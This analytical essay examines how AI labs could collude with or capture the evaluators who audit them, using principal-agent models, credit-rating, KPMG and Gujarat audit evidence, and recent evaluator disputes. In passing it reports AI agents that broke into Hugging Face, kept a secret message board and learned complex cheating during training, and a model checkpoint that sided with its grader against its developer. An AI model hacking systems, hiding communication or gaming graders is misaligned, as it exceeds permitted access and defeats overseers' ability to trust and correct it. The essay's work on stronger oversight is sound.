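| Lab's penalty doubles to 200 | 15% |
| Arbiter's penalty doubles to 400 | 10% |
| Reward for an adverse finding rises to 25 | 10% |
| Share of the payment that reaches the arbiter falls to 0.25 | 9% |
| Lab's gain rises to 150 | 28% |
| Lab's gain rises to 1,000 | not even certain exposure is enough |

A penalty on the arbiter deters collusion more than an equal penalty on the lab, because the lab's penalty only reduces the bribe, half of which would have been lost before it reached the arbiter. But an arbiter is usually much smaller than a lab and can pay only a limited fine. Kofman and Lawarrée address this limit with non-monetary punishments, from loss of face to prison.

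The last row is the most worrying for AI, where a release may be worth far more than any auditor's annual income. Its threshold applies if the lab keeps its gain after exposure. If exposure costs the lab the full 1,000, the threshold falls to about 71%, which is still very high.

Punishing labs more severely for failing an audit can make collusion harder to prevent. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer and so raises the cost of preventing collusion. In the illustration, a new fine of 50 for failing the audit makes a false pass worth 150 instead of 100, so the exposure needed to deter collusion rises from 18% to 28%. A regulator that makes passing mandatory should therefore expect to spend more on watching the arbiter. A penalty for collusion itself has the opposite effect, because it counts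 towards $F$.

In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) study a principal who can't commit in advance to carrying out audits. They show that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud may not make such an auditor worth hiring.

### A second auditor, some of the time

The principal can make exposure more likely by having a second auditor check the first. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model has internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are costly but never collude. The best contract may use the internal auditor every time and the external one at random.

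If an honest second auditor in the illustration caught nine in ten of the false passes it re-examined, it would have to re-examine a little over 20% of audits to bring the chance of exposure above 18%. These figures may be realistic for a large fraud such as the 60 re-scored answers. To catch small changes near the pass mark, the second auditor would have to re-examine more audits or use more prompts.

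In their prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarrée drop the assumption that the external auditor is honest. The principal sends two corruptible supervisors at the same time. If their reports differ, the principal rewards the one with evidence and punishes the other. An agent with 100 to gain can't offer both supervisors more than 50 each. If the reward and the punishment are each above 50, each supervisor does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. When both tell the truth, the principal pays no reward, so the scheme is cheaper than a bounty.

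The paper acknowledges that using two supervisors has weak points. The supervisors must not be able to talk to each other, collusion becomes more likely if the same people play repeatedly, and two supervisors cost twice as much as one. If the principal sends the second supervisor only some of the time, it can't prevent collusion by always telling the supervisors who came first, or by never telling them, under the paper's assumptions about rewards and punishments. It can prevent collusion by sometimes telling the second supervisor and leaving the agent unsure whether it has. A second supervisor who knows that the first one took a bribe is guaranteed a reward for exposing him, so he will demand more for his silence than the agent wants to pay.

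### What the condition leaves out

The inequality shows when a deal could benefit both sides, but many arbiters would refuse such a deal on principle. It assumes that both sides know the chance of exposure and don't mind risk, though a small arbiter may turn down odds that a rich lab would accept. The two sides also have to trust each other, since no court will enforce the bargain. The lab could refuse to pay after it passes, or the arbiter could take the money and report the failure anyway.

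The condition treats the arbiter as a single decision-maker, but a real organisation has staff. This can make collusion harder, because more people would have to keep the secret and any of them might report it. It can also make collusion easier, because one employee may accept a bribe that the organisation as a whole never would.

A lab may also pay the arbiter to test lightly instead of paying for a false verdict. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) includes a deal in which the agent pays the supervisor beforehand to stop monitoring. An arbiter that agrees to test lightly never has to lie about what it found. The condition also assumes that the lab pays, which it often doesn't need to do.

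### Collusion without a bribe

For convenience, Tirole treats the hidden rewards as money, but he expects them mostly to take other forms. He cites the French sociologist Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly and found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops. The foremen usually sided with their workers. Tirole argues that long relationships help hold such coalitions together, which he thinks explains why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around.

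Acemoglu, in *A Dynamic Model of Collusion*, shows how a monitor and an agent can collude even when they can't make a secret contract. The monitor must expect to profit from a continued relationship, and the agent must be able to credibly threaten those profits. Whether the threat is credible depends on how the principal, here the public, interprets a disagreement between the two. A lab that drops a critical arbiter looks guilty if the public suspects collusion, but if the public trusts the lab, it may conclude that the arbiter was incompetent, and the lab can drop the arbiter with little harm to itself.

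In the same illustration, suppose the arbiter receives no payment but expects future profits worth 50 from the lab, which it loses if it fails the model or if somebody exposes a false pass. It gains from a false pass when $50(1-q) \geq 5 + 200q$, which again holds as long as the chance of exposure, $q$, is at most 18%. But an inspector now has no payment to find and may see only a generous judgement. If the penalty for a generous judgement is 50 instead of 200, deterring the arbiter takes a 45% chance of exposure.

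The most obvious way for an arbiter to profit from siding with a lab is to be hired again. Even an arbiter that charges no fee can depend on the lab for access to models. An evaluator that builds its reputation on reports about unreleased models can't do its work if labs stop sharing them. An arbiter's employees may also own shares in the lab. If one of them owns $1 million of its stock and a pass would raise the price by 5%, that person gains $50,000 from a pass without any contact with the lab. An employee who hopes to work for the lab one day may not want to be known there for delaying its biggest release.

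A lab can benefit from choosing its arbiter even if all the candidates are honest. Suppose five arbiters mark free-text answers by slightly different standards, and each independently has a 30% chance of passing a borderline model. If the lab can consult all five before hiring one, the chance that at least one would pass the model is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Arbiters that want work will notice which ones get hired. According to Acemoglu, a monitor's behaviour depends on what it expects other monitors to do, so the same market can settle into strictness or leniency.

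Acemoglu's remedy differs from Suzuki's. When collusion rests on future profits, a flat fee combined with the threat of lawsuits may control the monitor better than a bonus for bad news. The model also implies that monitors with more monopoly power collude more, because they have more to lose if the relationship ends. That is a reason to be careful with proposals for a single licensed AI auditor that depends on the labs for its income.

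### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings offer a test of whether it matters who pays the arbiter. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. The two largest American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and S&P followed in July 1974.

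S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings four years after Moody's did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings as well.

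S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. This lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer of a typical bond $51,000 a year in 1974.

In the 2012 journal version, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain. The supervisor model predicts this pattern, but the study contains no evidence of a secret agreement. S&P may simply have become more generous to its new customers.

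Having investors pay for ratings again wouldn't guarantee neutrality. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises a study in which investor-paid ratings were biased according to what the raters' clients held. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but argues that removing this incentive alone wouldn't make ratings accurate.

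### Whether reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings reply that an agency depends on investors' confidence, so no single fee is worth losing it. In the collusion condition, this dependence makes $P$ very large, because an exposed arbiter loses all its clients, not just one.

The theoretical paper *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* supports this view. In its model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments in equilibrium. The paper attributes distorted ratings more to regulators' reliance on them than to who pays for them. For example, some rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated assets, which makes a high rating valuable even if nobody believes it. An AI law that required a pass from any licensed arbiter could have the same effect, since labs would need the pass whether or not the public trusted the arbiter.

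The closest thing to evidence comes from the same change in the 1970s. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argued that a direct contract creates an economic bond between agency and issuer. Bonsall found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to investor-paid ones, whereas they should have become worse predictors if payment had simply corrupted them. Bonsall therefore took the higher ratings in Jiang and colleagues' data as a sign of better information.

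Both findings can be true, because an agency that learns more from its customers may rank them better and still rate them all a little higher. In a pass-or-fail audit the higher ratings matter more, since a slightly generous arbiter can turn a fail into a pass. Better information doesn't easily explain why the increase appeared where fees were higher, though it might explain the increase for weaker bonds, where extra information is most useful.

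Neither study isolates the effect of reputation. The increase was only a fifth of a category, which suggests that something held S&P back, plausibly concern for its reputation. But that concern did not remove the effect of payment. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* makes the same objection to the reputation argument, citing Jiang and colleagues among others.

Concern for reputation also restrains bond raters more than it would restrain an arbiter running hidden AI tests. Defaults are public, so investors can eventually compare ratings with results. The study on CLS Blue Sky Blog found less bias when a company's investors were more sophisticated, which suggests that raters behave better when investors can check their work. Few people can check a verdict on secret prompts and weights. Leniency may also improve an arbiter's reputation among the labs that might hire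 it.

### How KPMG learned which audits would be inspected

An arbiter can have strong reasons to protect its reputation and still employ people who leak. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It selects some of a firm's past audits and looks for deficiencies in the working papers. The firm is not supposed to know in advance which audits will be selected, just as a lab is not supposed to see the prompts. In this case, the PCAOB was the arbiter, and KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, was in the lab's position.

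The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in a press release, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). PCAOB inspectors had found many deficiencies in KPMG's audits, and the firm had made improvement a priority. Senior staff sought and obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of inspection targets. They then oversaw a programme to review and revise working papers for audits on which KPMG had already issued its reports, so that the inspectors would find fewer deficiencies.

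KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Some staff lowered the pass mark by changing a number in a web link, and people sometimes passed with fewer than 25% of the answers right.

Employees of the regulator, the PCAOB, leaked the lists while looking for jobs at KPMG, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's (2019) summary of the SEC's order. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports prosecutors' claims that a PCAOB inspections leader passed confidential information to KPMG while she still worked for the board, and that a former colleague sent her details of the coming selections after she joined KPMG in 2015.

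The KPMG case fits the unpaid forms of collusion better than the bribe in the textbook model. A firm may legally offer a job to a regulator's employee, so little of the reward's value is lost in hiding it. KPMG also needed to win over only a few people with access to a list, rather than the PCAOB as an institution, so those people's career prospects and risk of punishment were what mattered.

The misconduct went on for several years before it came to light, according to an SEC enforcement director quoted in Accounting Today's *KPMG to pay $50M for cheating on PCAOB exams*. SEC Actions' *KPMG Pays $50 Million to Settle PCAOB Case with SEC* (2019) reports that the SEC took into account that the firm had reported the matters itself. This gives some support to the idea that large organisations contain people who will speak up. It also means that the regulator depended partly on the firm it was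 inspecting to learn that its own information had leaked.

The criminal penalties did not last. Law360's *2nd Circ. Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex-KPMG Exec* reported that a jury convicted a former KPMG partner and a former PCAOB official of fraud in March 2019, and that the court sentenced them to a year and a day and nine months in prison, respectively. A later appeals ruling in another case held that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans was not government property. The law firm King & Spalding reports that prosecutors then conceded they had not shown the PCAOB's information to be "property", as their case required, and in December 2023 the appeals court sent the case back for dismissal. Others who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions thrown out.

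A private evaluator's prompts might count as property even though a regulator's inspection lists did not. Still, anyone relying on a large $P$ to deter an arbiter's staff should check that leaking the secret is a crime.

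## Ties between AI evaluators and the labs they examine

None of the disputes described below has produced proof that an AI evaluator secretly agreed to help a lab. This is only mildly reassuring, because few outsiders could find such an agreement. The public record shows evaluators that depend on labs for money, models or permission to publish, and at least one that did not tell its readers about a lab's funding. Neither dependence nor nondisclosure proves collusion, but dependence gives an arbiter a reason to be lenient, and readers cannot allow for that if they don't know about the tie.

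### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, published FrontierMath in November 2024, a benchmark of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. At the same time, Epoch revised the FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark's creation. Earlier versions of the paper had not mentioned this support.

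A user of the online forum LessWrong pointed out the change in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied there that Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness, especially towards the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Epoch had told some of them that a lab was providing funding, but it hadn't done so systematically or named the lab.

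Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. In a fuller statement that month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was still finalising a hold-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

A hold-out set of 50 problems can expose a large fraud. A model that really solves 25% of such problems should get 12 or 13 right, while a model that solves 2% should get one. But a lab that has the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them, so the hold-out set also relies on the lab's good faith.

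OpenAI had run the December test itself. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the score but Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap has several innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the released model was not the one it had tested in December.

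FrontierMath is a clear case of an undisclosed tie. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch altered a score to please OpenAI. But anyone who read about the 25% score in December without seeing the revised paper had no reason to ask whether OpenAI already had the answers.

### Private tests on LMArena

LMArena ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. Labs advertise their rankings and can also test unreleased models on the site under code names.

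Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this private testing favours a few large companies. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, a figure that MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* also cites. A lab that tests many variants and picks the one with the highest score benefits partly from luck. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them.

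They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In their experiments, training on this kind of data greatly improved a model's results on similar prompts. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public for more than a year, and that a lab that submits more models isn't getting special treatment. It said it publishes a score only for the model a lab actually releases, so labs can't just report their best private result. It disputed several of the paper's numbers and objected that the simulations treated real differences between models as luck.

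This reasonably answers the charge of favouritism but doesn't fully deal with selection. A variant chosen for a lucky score should fall as new votes come in, but how far depends on how many old votes still count. Readers of the ranking also couldn't see how many variants had been tried to get a score.

Llama 4 also raised a simpler problem. The version that reached second place in April 2025 was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the downloadable version. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own policies. The downloadable version ranked much lower. This resembles the substitute model in the earlier example, except that LMArena seems to have been among those misled.

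LMArena depends on labs to supply the models it ranks, and in 2025 it began selling evaluations to them. However, its testing policy is open to many labs, which makes it different from a secret agreement with one lab.

### Who pays the evaluators

In late 2026, evaluators had no common rule about taking money from labs. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies whether humans could lose control of AI systems, takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that this free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

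METR can afford to refuse the labs' money because it has other donors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Yet METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and still depends on labs for access to unreleased models.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a similar policy. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. AVERI took no compensation for its test of Google's Gemini inside sealed hardware. Credits are less tempting than cash because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them, but losing them would still make its research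 more expensive.

Other evaluators are businesses. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which builds tests for industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Such funding can make a company less dependent on any one lab for a while, but investors will eventually expect it to find paying customers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is also building a security tool for monitoring AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). The companies it evaluates could plausibly become customers for that tool.

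Personal connections are common too. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked there for three years and left in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop AI tests. She told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, so evaluators don't always sympathise with a lab they used to work for. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, raise a more concrete problem, which is that evaluators who come from AI companies often can't sell their shares in those companies for some time.

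### Who decides what an evaluator may study and publish

A lab can influence an evaluation it hasn't paid for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate, and METR accepted no payment. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' secret message board from about 1,300 transcripts.

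MINT Research reports that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI wrote in its own report, published the same day, that complex cheating had increased during one training run and that the run had then reinforced it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how the behaviour arose. The limit on scope was agreed openly, and the investigators still published a damaging report, so the agreement is evidence that they depended on OpenAI, not that they colluded with it.

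Labs also control how much time an evaluator gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio said it narrowed its assessment and had only four days in the end. AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which it disclosed this, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A rushed evaluator may honestly find nothing, which helps the lab as much as a softened report would.

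Publication terms vary. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. AVERI gave Google a confidential report on the Gemini test, and neither published a safety score.

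Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a finding about the lab's past conduct doesn't need one.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September and spoke of "employee-like access". Evaluators with such access could read internal documents and talk to staff, so they might learn about problems that no outside test would reveal.

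Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in mid-September, with staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The staff will test safeguards and assess whether models will behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for their work directly. It cited the urgency of the task and said that in the long term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own funds.

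Accenture also helps Anthropic sell its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release about the embedded staff addressed this potential conflict of interest. The sales partnership was public, but people who read only the announcement would not have learned that the evaluators' employer earns money when Anthropic's products do well. Accenture could lose both the evaluation work and the sales work if its evaluators wrote a harsh report.

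### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

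Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers wrote in a public letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that other employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be fired next.

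OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces its statement that an internal investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It did not say what information was involved. The company said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

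Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for mishandling its secrets or used that rule as a pretext. The episode isn't evidence of collusion between METR and OpenAI, since two of the researchers say OpenAI objected to how they dealt with outside evaluators. But whichever account is true, it may make evaluators' work harder, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong have a reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

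### OpenAI's November pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger Zvi collected the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
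| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's role looks more like contract research than an audit, since its main audience is the company it studies. Zvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, though an evaluator that a lab may want to buy has an unusually strong financial reason to stay on good terms with that lab.

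Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. The lab can still withhold evidence, but readers can see that it has done so, unlike with the altered draft in the earlier example.

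Critics said the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager probably won't use that channel. Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

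Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could in many cases approve the individual members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Approving team members gives a lab some of the advantage of choosing the arbiter, even if everyone it approves is honest.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Its announcement includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. By late November the pilot had produced agreements and access terms. Its value as an audit will depend on the assessors' reports, which they have not yet written.

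### What evaluators gain and lose by working closely with labs

An evaluator that works closely with a lab can find things that a distant one would miss. Apollo argues that a model may begin to scheme partway through training, then learn to hide it or lose the visible signs before anyone tests the finished version. To check for this, an evaluator needs intermediate versions of the model, which only the lab has. Apollo examined such versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3. MINT Research reports that, in a scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with the grader against its developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time.

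Employees can also tell evaluators where to look. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Extra time with OpenAI's staff might have helped the investigators more than another large batch of files.

Evaluators have also done things that labs probably disliked. In November, METR reported on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up the development of new models, and the report led to calls for regulation. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator that only wanted to please its clients probably wouldn't have done either. Dependence on labs hasn't silenced evaluators, then, but we can't tell from these cases how often one has softened a sentence or avoided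 an awkward question to keep its access.

The case for deep access is strong, and keeping evaluators at a distance would make their audits worse. The greater danger is that the lab can narrow or end the access whenever it likes. Even an evaluator that refuses all payment faces this risk, as the limits on the Hugging Face investigation show. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms. He thinks this will change only if the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be.

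## Rules on who chooses, pays and checks the arbiter

A law that required outside audits would still have to settle who appoints the arbiter, pays it and checks its work. Most proposals borrow their rules from accounting, aviation safety and pollution control, and each rule changes a different term in the earlier condition for a bargain between lab and arbiter, $k(G - qF) \geq w + qP$. Here $G$ is the lab's gain from a false pass, $q$ is the chance of exposure, $F$ and $P$ are the penalties on the lab and the arbiter, $k$ is the share of a payment that reaches the arbiter, and $w$ is the arbiter's reward for honesty.

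### What each rule changes in the bargain

Having a regulator or a lottery assign the arbiter helps mainly against unpaid collusion, in which the arbiter goes easy on a lab because it hopes for more work. Under assignment, leniency doesn't win the arbiter extra contracts, and the lab can't sound out several arbiters and choose the most lenient. Assignment does less against ordinary bribes, because the lab can still approach the arbiter after it is assigned.

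Payment from a common fund lowers $k$, because a lab can no longer hide a reward in the fee and has to find a secret route on which more of the money gets lost or noticed. Koivula and Tlaie propose such a fund for AI, from which an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or by their estimate roughly $10 million to $50 million. They would like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and supply the first money. The fund would make an assessor independent of any single lab but not of the labs as a group. If all the contributors prefer gentle audits, the fund's managers will feel pressure to go easy on the labs, which is presumably why Koivula and Tlaie also want civil society involved in running it.

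A limit on revenue from one client reduces the future business that an arbiter can lose by failing a model. In the earlier illustration, cutting the value of that business from 50 to 20 lowers the chance of exposure needed to keep the arbiter honest from 18% to about 7%. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, but there may be too few leading labs for this to work. An arbiter that served six labs equally and had no other clients would earn about 17% of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or the regulator would have to raise the limit.

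A ban on shareholdings removes a reward that no inspector could trace as a payment. Banning side work lowers $k$ by closing an efficient channel for disguised payments. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud. A cooling-off period, during which an arbiter's staff may not join the lab, also lowers $k$, because a job promised for two years' time is worth less than one that starts next month. The lab may change its mind, and no court will enforce the promise.

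Rotation forces the lab to change arbiters every few years, which limits what the two can gain from a long relationship. It also raises $q$, because the next arbiter may find what the last one hid. But if the lab chooses the successor, arbiters still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Repeat audits by another party raise $q$ more directly and can happen before the arbiter changes.

Protecting whistleblowers raises $q$ where records don't help, for example when the arbiter leaked prompts and the model then gave correct answers. Rewarding whistleblowers also raises the amount the lab must pay to keep them quiet. Suppose five of the arbiter's employees know about a false pass worth 100 to the lab, and each could claim 10 for reporting it. Each must then receive at least 10 from the lab to stay quiet. If half of every secret payment is lost on the way, the lab must pay 100 in total, which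 is its whole gain.

Licensing and liability increase $P$, since a dishonest arbiter can lose its right to work or have to pay damages. But a regulator will hesitate to revoke an arbiter's license if only three arbiters are qualified. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that heavy liability may lead auditors, who have far less money than labs, to refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. A lab might also sue over an honest report that hurt its share price. The paper therefore recommends legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow best practice, drafted so that somebody remains liable when harm occurs.

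### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence on such rules. It reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in their waste water and smoke.

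The old system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Yet many auditors evidently hadn't taken all the readings they reported. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

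The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. They assigned auditors to the 233 at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants, made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.

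In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Late that year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. The colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' back-checks.

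The new rules cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit when the true share was 14%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, which is encouraging for a field that can't easily replace its auditors.

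The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the drop also partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves it.

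### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all three together. The accuracy bonus came later, and reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But no group of plants had the other changes without the bonus in the second year, so something else could have caused part of the rise.

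Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If the fee rises and nobody checks the readings, the auditor can pocket the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If the colleges check the readings but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If a lottery assigns the auditors but the fee doesn't cover the laboratory work, they still have a reason to make up numbers. This fits the bargaining condition, in which the lab can get around a change to one term by using another.

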